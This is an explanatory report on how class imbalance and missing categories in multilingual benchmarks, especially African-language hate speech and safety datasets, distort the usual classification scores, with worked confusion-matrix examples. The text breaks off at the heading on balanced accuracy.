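# Class imbalance and rare categories in multilingual benchmarks

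## What is class imbalance in a multilingual benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, used to measure how well a language model performs a task. A multilingual benchmark has items in several languages. Many benchmarks test classification, in which the model reads a text and assigns it to one of a few classes, such as "hateful", "abusive" or "neutral". Class imbalance means that the classes have very unequal numbers of items. According to Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, how small a class must be to count as a minority depends on the task, the dataset and the number of classes.

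Class imbalance within one language is an old and well-studied problem. It is harder to see in a multilingual benchmark, because a class can be common in one language and rare or absent in another, and totals over all languages hide the difference.

### How a benchmark tests a model

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a hate speech collection of tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers, usually three or four per tweet, marked each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. The majority's choice became the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. To test a language model, the researchers gave it a prompt with a tweet and definitions of the three classes, and told it to pick a class. In one of their five prompt wordings, the model has to explain its reasoning before writing HATE, ABUSIVE or NEUTRAL.

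A language model, however, returns text, which a program has to turn into a class. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this step label mapping. The program can search the answer for the expected words, or the prompt can request a structured answer with a single field for the class. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) covers both methods. Either way, the tester gets one decision per item and no probability, so nobody can make the model stricter or laxer afterwards by moving a threshold.

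Some answers fit no class because the model stops early, names two labels or never commits to one. In its experiments on ill-posed questions, *TIPS* (2026) counts such answers as errors and includes every test item in its main scores. Dropping these answers would shrink the test, most of all in languages where the model most often departs from the expected format. This would be a particular problem for classes that already have few items.

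The program then compares the model's class with the gold label for each item. Gold labels are more reliable in some languages than in others. Muhammad and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They found 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu, and 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya.

### The table of counts

Before anyone runs a model, a benchmark already has a shape, and a table of classes by languages shows it. These are the counts for five of the AfriHate languages, with training and test items together:

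| Class | Amharic | Swahili | Twi | Hausa | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,246 | 3,974 | 443 | 343 | 150 |
| Abusive | 1,353 | 7,708 | 3,278 | 2,336 | 2,655 |
| Neutral | 1,359 | 9,410 | 180 | 3,965 | 2,074 |
| All classes | 4,958 | 21,092 | 3,901 | 6,644 | 4,879 |
| Prevalence of "hateful" | 45% | 19% | 11% | 5% | 3% |

Each column is a language slice, the part of the benchmark in one language. Each entry for one class in one language is a cell, though strictly a benchmark cell contains only the test items, which are a fraction of the numbers above. The prevalence of a class is its share of a slice or of a whole dataset, P / T, where P is the number of items in the class and T is the total number of items.

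The five languages have 7,156 hateful tweets in total, but Amharic and Swahili account for 87% of them and Yorùbá for 2%. Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 items of each class in every test set, which leaves at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets for training and development. The scarce class also varies by language, and in Twi it is "neutral".

A common measure of class imbalance is the ratio of the largest class to the smallest. It is 1.7 in the Amharic slice and almost 18 in the Yorùbá slice. This ratio describes most of the imbalance when there are only three classes, but with dozens of classes the shape of the distribution also matters. Henning and colleagues distinguish step imbalance, where the small classes are all about equally small, from a long tail, where a few classes hold most of the items and the rest have very few each.

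### Three faults in the counts

A table of counts can be uneven because the class totals are unequal, the mix of classes differs between languages, or some cells are empty. A real benchmark may have all three, but they cause different problems, so it helps to look at each nearly in isolation.

Unequal class totals are the familiar kind. The CheckThat! 2025 competition included a task in which systems sort sentences into objective and subjective ones. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) lists the sentences per language, and in one of the test portions English and Italian look like this:

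| Class | English | Italian | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 362 | 377 | 739 |
| Subjective | 122 | 136 | 258 |
| Prevalence of "subjective" | 25% | 27% | 26% |

Objective sentences outnumber subjective ones by almost three to one, and the ratio is nearly the same in English and Italian, so the imbalance affects scores in both languages about equally. The ratio is much steeper in EuroVerdict, a fact-checking dataset in eight European languages. Its English slice contains 181 refuted claims and 9 others, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). That study computed accuracy on the refuted claims alone, so a model that answered "refuted" every time would have scored 100%. The paper acknowledges this risk and bases its conclusions on how scores change between conditions, which is a reasonable defence but doesn't help a reader who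 only wants to know how good a model is.

Language-specific imbalance is a mix of classes that differs from one language to another, and it can hide behind perfectly even totals. Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, constructed a clean case on purpose. They started from XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). From it they drew a training set with these proportions, given here per 600 pairs:

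| Class | French | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Contradiction | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| All classes | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The three classes have equal totals in the right-hand column, and the two languages have equal totals in the bottom row. But half of the French pairs are entailments, against one in six of the English pairs, so the language of a pair helps predict its label. The marginal distributions, of classes and of languages taken separately, are uniform, while the joint distribution of the two is skewed. "Imbalance" in the older literature usually refers to the marginal distribution of classes, so a dataset can pass the usual check and still have this skew. Jung and van der Plas kept their test sets balanced because they wanted to study how training on skewed data affects a model. In naturally occurring data, the skew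 tends to affect both training and test items and to occur alongside unequal totals.

An empty cell is a class with no items at all in some language. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, collected texts in 28 languages and had fluent speakers mark the emotions in them. Most languages have all six emotions. English and Afrikaans each lack one:

| Emotion | English | Afrikaans |
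|---|---|---|
| Anger | present | present |
| Disgust | none | present |
| Fear | present | present |
| Joy | present | present |
| Sadness | present | present |
| Surprise | present | none |

The reason given is that the class had too few examples, so a cell that held very few now holds none. Even a large slice can lack a class, since English, with 5,651 texts, is the second-largest in the collection. The missing class is not always a minor one. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) describes a fact-checking dataset with claims in ten languages, which a model has to judge true or false. Most of the true claims are in English and Portuguese, and the Arabic slice has only false ones, so it can't be used to test whether a model recognises a true claim in Arabic.

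Sometimes a category is missing from every dataset in a language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, examining each language slice separately. They found seven slices for Hausa and eight for French. None of the Hausa slices has a self-harm label, whether the text is original, translated or synthetic. French has self-harm items written by native speakers as well as translated ones. Listing only the datasets for each language would make Hausa and French look almost equally well covered.

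### Why the small classes matter

The rare class is often the one the test is meant to detect. Hate speech detectors, for example, exist to find hateful posts, which Henning and colleagues note are a small minority on Twitter. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples of 20,000 tweets per language from a single day in September 2022 and had three people label each tweet. Averaged over the samples, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The figure was 1.0% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian, or about 200 and 60 tweets. The remaining tweets, more than 19,000 in each language, mainly test whether a model leaves harmless or merely offensive posts alone.

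Many languages have no safety test. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and counted roughly 25 dataset-language pairs that concern safety or toxicity, almost all in better-resourced languages.

### The confusion matrix

Evaluation has two steps, as Opitz (2024) sets out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. The tester first sorts the model's answers into a confusion matrix, a table that sets the gold labels against the model's labels, and then condenses that table into a single number. The second step always loses information, so no metric can be perfect. With two classes, and "hateful" as the class of interest, the matrix has four entries:

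| | Model: hateful | Model: neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label: hateful | TP (true positives), hateful posts caught | FN (false negatives), hateful posts missed |
| Gold label: neutral | FP (false positives), false alarms | TN (true negatives), neutral posts left alone |

Each row splits one cell of the table of counts. TP + FN is the number of hateful posts in the language, and FP + TN is the number of neutral ones. We compute three quantities from these four entries.

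- Recall is the share of truly hateful posts that the model labels hateful: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of posts labelled hateful that truly are: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false positive rate is the share of neutral posts that the model wrongly labels hateful: FP / (FP + TN).

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through a test of 1,000 items, 100 of them in the class of interest. The model correctly identifies 80 of those 100 and raises 90 false alarms among the other 900. Recall is therefore 80/100, or 80%, the false positive rate is 90/900, or 10%, and precision is 80/170, or 47%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the confusion matrix, so each depends on how the model handles one true class. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes items from both classes.

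With three or more classes, the same formulas apply to one class at a time, with all the others grouped together. In a benchmark with hateful, abusive and neutral posts, an abusive post that the model labels hateful is a false alarm for "hateful" and a miss for "abusive". The choice of class matters because the same matrix gives different precision for "hateful" and "neutral".

### One model, two languages

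Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 posts in language A, of which 300 are hateful and 700 neutral, and 1,000 posts in language B, of which 30 are hateful and 970 neutral. The prevalence of hateful posts is 30% in A and 3% in B. The classes are also unequal overall, with 330 hateful posts and 1,670 neutral ones, though each language has examples of both.

In both languages, the same model catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the neutral ones.

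| Language A | Model: hateful | Model: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: hateful | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Gold label: neutral | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

| Language B | Model: hateful | Model: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: hateful | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Gold label: neutral | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The model catches the same share of hateful posts in A and B, and it wrongly flags the same share of neutral posts. But a flagged post is much more likely to be hateful in A, where 240 of the 310 flagged posts are hateful, than in B, where only 24 of the 121 are and the other 97 are false alarms. Whether the model looks equally good in both languages therefore depends on the score, because some of the usual scores are computed along the rows of the matrix and others along the columns.

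## Why do some categories almost vanish in some languages, and how common is it?

A category can be small in one language because its speakers write less of that kind of text. It can also be small because of how the texts were found, who labelled them and which labels they used. Readers can examine these causes separately in AfriHate, because Muhammad and colleagues published their search terms, annotation steps and counts for all 15 languages.

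### How the AfriHate team found its tweets

Random sampling finds very little hate speech. At HateDay's average rate of 0.7%, a team would have to read more than 140,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Muhammad and colleagues instead searched for tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive. They could download up to 10 million tweets a month, dating from 2012 to 2023, but Twitter's interface could identify only two of their languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. They therefore searched by keywords, hashtags, user names, common words and locations, and trained their own model to identify the language of a tweet.

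Native speakers drew up the first keyword lists. Social media influencers then asked their followers to submit hateful or abusive words through an anonymous form, and the team added words from two existing lexicons. The finished lists range from 20 hate terms for Twi to 264 for Kinyarwanda.

The team next labelled a random sample of the collected tweets in each language as a pilot. Although the search had targeted hateful and abusive words, the classes were very uneven, and most of the Hausa tweets were neutral. Some keywords mean different things in different regions. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Hausa is spoken mainly in the north, so a search for this word probably returns many friendly tweets.

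In the eight languages with the worst imbalance, the team added a step it called pre-annotation. Annotators went through a separate pool of tweets and picked out those that looked hateful or abusive. Three annotators then labelled each picked tweet, and the original pick counted as a fourth vote.

Some slices have a different origin. For Twi and Kinyarwanda, native speakers gathered all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post hateful or abusive content. For Swahili, the team relabelled tweets from three datasets that other researchers had built to study sentiment, political misinformation and hate speech. The Nigerian Pidgin slice includes part of an older hate speech dataset.

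### The counts in all 15 languages

The paper's table of classes has the columns for Algerian and Moroccan Arabic the wrong way round. The files that Muhammad and colleagues released settle the matter, with about 1,250 tweets in Algerian Arabic and 4,630 in Moroccan Arabic. These are the counts with that correction, in order of the prevalence of "hateful":

| Language | Hateful | Abusive | Neutral | Prevalence of "hateful" | Pre-annotation |
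|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 1,070 | 1,062 | 58% | no |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 667 | 2,072 | 46% | no |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 1,353 | 1,359 | 45% | no |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 1,146 | 2,308 | 27% | yes |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 7,708 | 9,410 | 19% | no |
| Moroccan Arabic | 674 | 2,270 | 1,690 | 15% | yes |
| Algerian Arabic | 162 | 778 | 310 | 13% | no |
| Twi | 443 | 3,278 | 180 | 11% | yes |
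| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 5,238 | 4,184 | 11% | yes |
| Somali | 388 | 1,404 | 2,868 | 8% | no |
| Xhosa | 210 | 1,550 | 1,923 | 6% | yes |
| Hausa | 343 | 2,336 | 3,965 | 5% | yes |
| Igbo | 251 | 3,510 | 1,242 | 5% | yes |
| Zulu | 147 | 1,839 | 2,322 | 3% | yes |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 2,655 | 2,074 | 3% | no |

"Hateful" is 19 times as prevalent in Tigrinya as in Yorùbá. By these counts, "hateful" is the smallest class in ten of the 15 languages, although the number given in the paper's text is nine. The smallest class is "neutral" in Twi and Tigrinya, and "abusive" in Oromo, Amharic and Kinyarwanda.

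Hausa, Igbo, Xhosa and Zulu all went through pre-annotation, but only 3% to 6% of the tweets in each language are labelled hateful. This is probably because annotators picked tweets that looked either hateful or abusive, and abuse is much easier to find. In Igbo, 70% of the final tweets are abusive and 5% are hateful.

The table does not show a finer imbalance in the targets of hateful tweets. Annotators marked each hateful tweet's target as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. The published target counts seem to include individual annotators' choices, because in some languages they exceed the number of hateful tweets. Zulu, for instance, has 241 marks for ethnicity but only 147 hateful tweets. Even on this generous count, eight of the 15 languages have no marks for disability, and Swahili has 112 of the 182 that exist. In Zulu, every mark is for ethnicity or "other".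 In most of its languages, AfriHate therefore cannot be used to test whether a model recognises hatred of disabled people, although it nominally covers that target in all 15.

### Dividing a small class between training and testing

Muhammad and colleagues usually put about 70% of each slice in a training set, from which a model learns, 15% in a development set for adjusting the model, and 15% in a test set. A 15% share would put only 22 hateful Zulu tweets in the test set. The team's minimum of 100 test tweets per class prevents this.

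The published sizes fit a simple procedure: take 15% of each class, or 100 tweets where 15% would be fewer. For Zulu this gives a test set of 724 tweets, and the actual test set has 728. The rule makes the test more reliable, but it uses up most of the smallest classes:

| | Hateful, Zulu | Hateful, Yorùbá | Neutral, Twi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets in the class | 147 | 150 | 180 |
| In the test set, at least | 100 | 100 | 100 |
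| Left for training and development, at most | 47 | 50 | 80 |
| Prevalence in the test set, at least | 14% | 12% | 14% |
| Prevalence in training and development, at most | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The rare class in Zulu and Yorùbá is about ten times as common in the test set as in the training data. Neither the training share nor the test share matches the 3% in the slice as a whole, and the test share is far above the 0.7% average in HateDay's random samples. A reader who sees only the test set would conclude that Zulu has a moderate imbalance.

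People who reuse a dataset can also change its category counts unintentionally. KoseiUemura, a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face, prepared a copy of AfriHate for the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests models that turn texts into lists of numbers. The copy leaves out duplicates and some texts that appeared in both the training and test sets, which reduced the Zulu test set from 728 tweets to 498 but the Yorùbá one only from 819 to 815. Its description gives label counts only for all 15 languages pooled, with 3,017 hateful tweets out of 14,250. The original test sets also total 14,250 tweets, so the counts predate the cleaning and don't show how many hateful Zulu tweets remain.

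### Scores on the smallest classes

Muhammad and colleagues compared several kinds of model. One was AfroXLMR-76L, which had already learned from text in all 15 languages. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on labelled tweets, either from one language at a time or from all 15 together. They also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, by giving it 20 labelled examples in the prompt. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, multiplied by 100:

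| Class and language | Fine-tuned on one language | Fine-tuned on all 15 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, Tigrinya | 83 | 85 | 64 |
| Hateful, Zulu | 69 | 80 | 68 |
| Hateful, Algerian Arabic | 27 | 56 | 71 |
| Hateful, Yorùbá | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| Neutral, Twi | 22 | 40 | 48 |

With at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets to learn from, the fine-tuned model almost never got that class right, though it scored above 80 on the other two Yorùbá classes. Training on the other languages as well helped a little. GPT-4o did far better on hateful Yorùbá tweets, probably because it depends much less on labelled examples of that class. But it did worse than the fine-tuned models in many languages with plenty of such examples, including Tigrinya.

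Zulu has as few hateful tweets as Yorùbá, yet the model fine-tuned on Zulu alone scored 69 on them. These results come from a single training run, but a gap of 62 points is too large to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that hateful Zulu tweets are more alike, since almost all the target marks are for ethnicity, while the Yorùbá marks are spread over all six targets. Another is that some of the test tweets were also in the training data. Cleaning removed almost a third of the Zulu test set as duplicates or overlaps with the training data, but only four Yorùbá tweets. In either case, the size of a class does not by itself determine how hard it is to learn.

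### Why the counts differ so much

Real differences between communities probably account for part of the spread. The three slices with the highest prevalence of "hateful" are in languages of Ethiopia, and politics is the most common target in all three. The collection period includes the war in Tigray, which began in 2020. But a real difference of 19 to 1 is hard to believe. HateDay, which was built without searching for hate, found a difference of only about three to one between German and Indonesian. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the varying class counts both to differences between the languages and to their own collection methods.

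The effect of the collection method is clearest in Twi, where only 5% of the tweets are labeled "neutral" because the people who gathered them were looking for offensive ones. Otherwise "neutral" should be by far the largest class, since most of what people write in any language is neither hateful nor abusive. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that the collection method also explains the high agreement among the Twi and Kinyarwanda annotators, who mostly saw tweets that someone already thought suspicious.

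The keyword lists also seem to matter, based on a rough check of the published numbers. In the lists for Hausa, Twi, Xhosa and Zulu, about a fifth of the words are hate terms and the rest are terms of abuse. Between 7% and 13% of the hateful or abusive tweets in those languages are hateful. In Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Oromo and Tigrinya, hate terms make up 42% to 54% of the lists, and 53% to 77% of the hateful or abusive tweets are hateful. Two languages don't fit this pattern. Nigerian Pidgin has a balanced list but few hateful tweets, and Yorùbá has 68 hate terms, more than Tigrinya, but the lowest prevalence of all. The cause could also run the other way, if speakers could think of fewer hate terms in languages where hate speech is less common.

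When a search finds few examples of a category, a team can look for more by labeling more data, but a shortage of annotators limits how much it can label. Muhammad and colleagues could not hire annotators for these languages on the usual crowdsourcing platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, so they recruited and trained 3 to 11 native speakers per language. At the prevalence in the Zulu slice, each of the three Zulu annotators would have had to label about 29,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

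There is also a limit to how much abusive text a person should have to read. In an August 2026 audit of safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French, Onuoha and colleagues found at least one case where researchers had avoided repeated labelling to protect annotators. The burden is heaviest in languages with few annotators, because the same people would have to read everything.

Another cause is the use of categories devised for a different language. Many of the datasets in that audit take their categories from English-language schemes, and the audit counted at least ten schemes that do not match one another. Annotators may not share the distinctions these schemes require. In the Kenyan part of the XTREMESPEECH dataset, local fact-checkers had to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Their agreement was only 0.13, not far above chance. Onuoha and colleagues attribute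 this to the categories, not the annotators. That is plausible, though most of the passages mix Swahili with other languages, which may have made them harder to judge. With agreement so low, the number of items in each class depends heavily on who labelled them.

A category's definition alone can leave it empty in a language. One Hausa resource in the audit contains prompts that a native speaker wrote about violence against individuals. The audit defines extremism as ideological, organised or communal violence, so the Hausa cell for extremism is empty.

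Finally, researchers build datasets about what matters to them at the time. Swahili has misinformation data by native speakers because a group of researchers collected tweets about an election. The audit found no such data in French, which has far more language technology overall. Onuoha and colleagues consider this their clearest evidence that gaps don't simply follow from a lack of resources. Even English, the best-resourced language, lacks the "disgust" category in BRIGHTER.

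### How common the gaps are across benchmarks

The widest survey is the October 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, which covers 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets. An AI model extracted each dataset's details from its paper, and people checked them. The audit counts each dataset-language pair once, even when several benchmarks reuse the same dataset.

Researchers sorted languages by the amount of data available and tasks into 15 types, such as translation, mathematics and safety. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 types. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have tests for one to three, often within a single benchmark. In the lowest group, translation and sentiment or similar classification together account for 54% of the pairings of language and task. Safety, coding and instruction following account for about 1% each.

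The audit's total of roughly 25 dataset-language pairings for safety is too low. Two of the benchmarks it lists, PolygloToxicityPrompts and LinguaSafe, already account for 29, since they cover 17 and 12 languages according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The audit's figure may refer only to the ten best-resourced languages, where it reports that safety makes up 7% of 360 pairings, or about 25. The same calculation for the lowest-resourced group gives about two pairings out of 178, so the audit's conclusion that low-resource languages have almost no safety tests still holds. Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies, reach a similar view and note that African languages in particular have fewer safety benchmarks than those of other multilingual regions.

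The number of languages that appear in only one dataset is also uncertain. The audit reports 48 of 219 languages, which is 22%, but gives the share as 36% or 37%. Either way, at least a fifth of the languages have no second dataset to check a result against.

The audit counts tasks and languages, not the classes within each task, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a dataset has a class as small as the hateful Yorùbá tweets. Translators worked from English originals for 56% of the pairings, and a translated test normally has the same number of items per class in every language. Language-specific imbalance is therefore mostly a problem in the 36% that people wrote or collected in the language itself. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of such data.

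Model developers rarely report results even for the tests that exist. The audit examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, and four of them (Tiny Aya, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and CommandA) reported multilingual safety tests. About a third reported no results on any multilingual dataset. Datasets with original material in African or Indian languages, such as AfroBench and MILU, hardly appear in the reports.

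### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

Onuoha and colleagues looked at fewer languages in more detail. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent low, middle and high levels of resources, and found 20 datasets containing 25 language slices. For each slice they filled in 31 fields, including its size, source and labellers. They compared the description in the paper with the dataset's online page and the available files. They then mapped the datasets' own labels onto six categories of harm.

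The resulting table is like the one for AfriHate, but each cell gives the kind of data instead of a count. "Native" means people wrote the items in that language or collected them from it. "Adapted" means native speakers translated the items and adjusted them to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | native | native | native and translated |
| Harassment | native | native | native and translated |
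| Self-harm | none | adapted only | native and translated |
| Extremism | none | native, in part | translated only |
| Sexual content | translated only | adapted only | native and translated |
| Misinformation | machine-written or translated only | native | translated only |

Hausa has native data for two of the six categories, and Swahili and French each have it for four, though not the same four. Neither African language has native data for self-harm or sexual content. Onuoha and colleagues consider this the most serious gap, because people often talk about these subjects indirectly, in idioms that a translation from English would miss. They acknowledge the limits of their method. They found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and one person assessed each slice, so "none" means that they found no dataset, though one may exist.

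Some data described in papers is missing from the released datasets. The NaijaOffens paper describes 17,150 labelled Hausa tweets, but the folder that should contain them does not exist. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa items, but only 300 have been released. This kind of mismatch was found only in Hausa, the language where missing data does the most harm.

Swahili has ten slices, more than French, which has eight, but four of its datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, each with its own labels. AfriHate's Swahili tweets come from three earlier collections, and a separate dataset on political hate speech merges the same three into a set of 101,014 items. Two of those collections, AfriSenti and PolitiKweli, are also in the audit as separate datasets. Adding up the sizes of the four datasets would therefore count many tweets several times, and a model that does well on two of them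 has not passed two independent tests.

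## How do the usual scores behave when a category is rare?

In both languages of the invented example, the model catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the neutral ones. Hateful posts make up 30% of language A but only 3% of language B. Among 1,000 posts in B, the model catches 24 hateful posts, misses 6 and raises 97 false alarms. The table below gives the usual scores for both languages. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of a model that answers "neutral" to every post in B.

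| Score | Language A | Language B | Always "neutral" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (= micro-F1) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Recall for "hateful" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Precision for "hateful" | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0/0 |
| F1 for "hateful" | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0 |
| F1 for "neutral" | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Macro-F1 (averaged F1) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1 (F1 of averages) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
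| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0/0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If a model flags nothing, two of its scores are zero divided by zero, which software usually reports as zero. A similar problem arises when a language has no items of a class.

### Accuracy and micro-F1

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly, (TP + TN) / N, where N is the number of items. We can also write it as an average of the recall of each class, with the prevalences as weights:

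- Language A: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.87
- Language B: 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.897

The model's accuracy is higher in B because it does better on neutral posts, and B has more of them. Only 3% of the posts in B are hateful, so the useless model, which labels every post neutral, still reaches an accuracy of 0.97.

Micro-F1 equals accuracy whenever each item has exactly one label, so it is no better at revealing errors on rare classes. To compute it, testers add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and put the sums into the F1 formula. Every wrong answer is a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the class it should have chosen, so the two error sums are equal. B has 897 right answers and 103 wrong ones, so its micro-F1 is 2 × 897 / (2 × 897 + 103 + 103) = 0.897, the same as its accuracy.

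### Precision and F1

Adding more neutral posts to a test leaves recall and the false positive rate (FPR) where they were, but it lowers precision. If π is the prevalence of hateful posts, the model correctly flags a share recall × π of all posts and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − π), so

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The ratio of right flags to wrong ones is (recall / FPR) × (π / (1 − π)). The first factor depends on the model and equals 8 in both languages. The second depends on how common the category is in the language, and is 0.43 in A and 0.03 in B. The model therefore makes about 3.4 right flags for every wrong one in A, and about one right flag for every four wrong ones in B.

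As the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 can be written in two ways:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In B it is 0.32, whereas the ordinary average of 0.20 and 0.80 would be 0.50. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the 873 neutral posts that the model did not flag do not raise the F1 for "hateful".

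The next table keeps the model fixed and changes only the prevalence of hateful posts.

| Prevalence of "hateful" | Accuracy | Precision | F1 for "hateful" | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 30% (language A) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 3% (language B) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
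| 1% | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 0.3% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The last row uses the prevalence that HateDay found in Indonesian. At that prevalence, a model that labels every post "neutral" gets a macro-F1 of 0.499, slightly more than the 0.496 of the model that detects four in five hateful posts.

The way a benchmark's builders split their data can therefore change these scores. In the Zulu part of AfriHate, "hateful" is about four times as common in the test set as in the full Zulu data. A model with the error rates of the invented example would have a precision of 56% on the test set and 22% on all the Zulu data.

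### Two scores called macro-F1

Macro-F1 is the score researchers most often choose for uneven classes, but two formulas go by that name. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages".

Averaged F1 takes the F1 of each class and then the plain average. In B this is (0.318 + 0.944) / 2 = 0.63.

F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of precision averaged over classes and recall averaged over classes. In B, precision averages (0.198 + 0.993) / 2 = 0.596 and recall averages (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, so the score is 0.70. The near-perfect precision on neutral posts offsets the poor precision on hateful ones before the harmonic mean is taken. In A, where precision and recall are close for both classes, the formulas agree to three decimals.

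Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a model puts nearly all of 10,200 items into one of two classes and gets 10,000 wrong as a result. Its averaged F1 is 0.02 and its F1 of averages is 0.50. They also generated 1,000 test sets with a 95-to-5 split and labelled the items at random. The best of these random labellings scored about 0.41 by averaged F1 and 0.56 by F1 of averages. The two formulas can also rank a pair of models differently.

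They recommend averaged F1, because people who choose macro-F1 usually want frequent and infrequent classes to count equally. At the least, they ask researchers to name the formula. Opitz later read the overview papers of 42 recent classification competitions in SemEval, a large annual event in language technology. Macro-F1 was the most common metric, but only ten papers gave the formula for their metric. One team discovered too late that it had tuned its system to averaged F1 while the organisers computed F1 of averages. In this report, "macro-F1" without a qualifier means averaged F1.

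### Weighted F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation

Weighted F1 also averages the F1 scores of the classes, but it weights each class by its prevalence. In B it is 0.03 × 0.318 + 0.97 × 0.944 = 0.93, so "hateful" has almost no influence, and the useless model scores higher, at 0.96. Researchers sometimes report weighted F1 as a correction for imbalance, though it behaves much like accuracy.

Weighted F1 has an odd defect, in that it can rise when a model makes an additional error, as Opitz proves. Suppose a test has ten neutral, ten hateful and ten abusive posts. A model gets every neutral post right but labels every hateful post abusive and every abusive post hateful, so its weighted F1 is 0.333. If we add an eleventh neutral post and the model labels it hateful, the score rises to 0.338, because the extra post gives more weight to "neutral", the only class the model predicts well.

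Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the model assigned the same number of each label without reading the posts. In B, the model labels 12.1% of posts hateful and 3% truly are, so chance agreement is 0.121 × 0.03 + 0.879 × 0.97 = 0.856. Accuracy is 0.897, so kappa is (0.897 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) = 0.28. In A, chance agreement is 0.576 and kappa is 0.69.

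The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the model's labels and the gold labels go together, from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Kappa is 0.69 in language A and 0.37 in language B. The main advantage of kappa and MCC is that a model that always predicts the same category scores zero on both (on MCC, once the software has replaced 0/0 with zero). But both still depend on prevalence, so a reader who compared kappa across the two languages would wrongly conclude that the model is much worse in B.

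### Balanced accuracy and what the scores have in common

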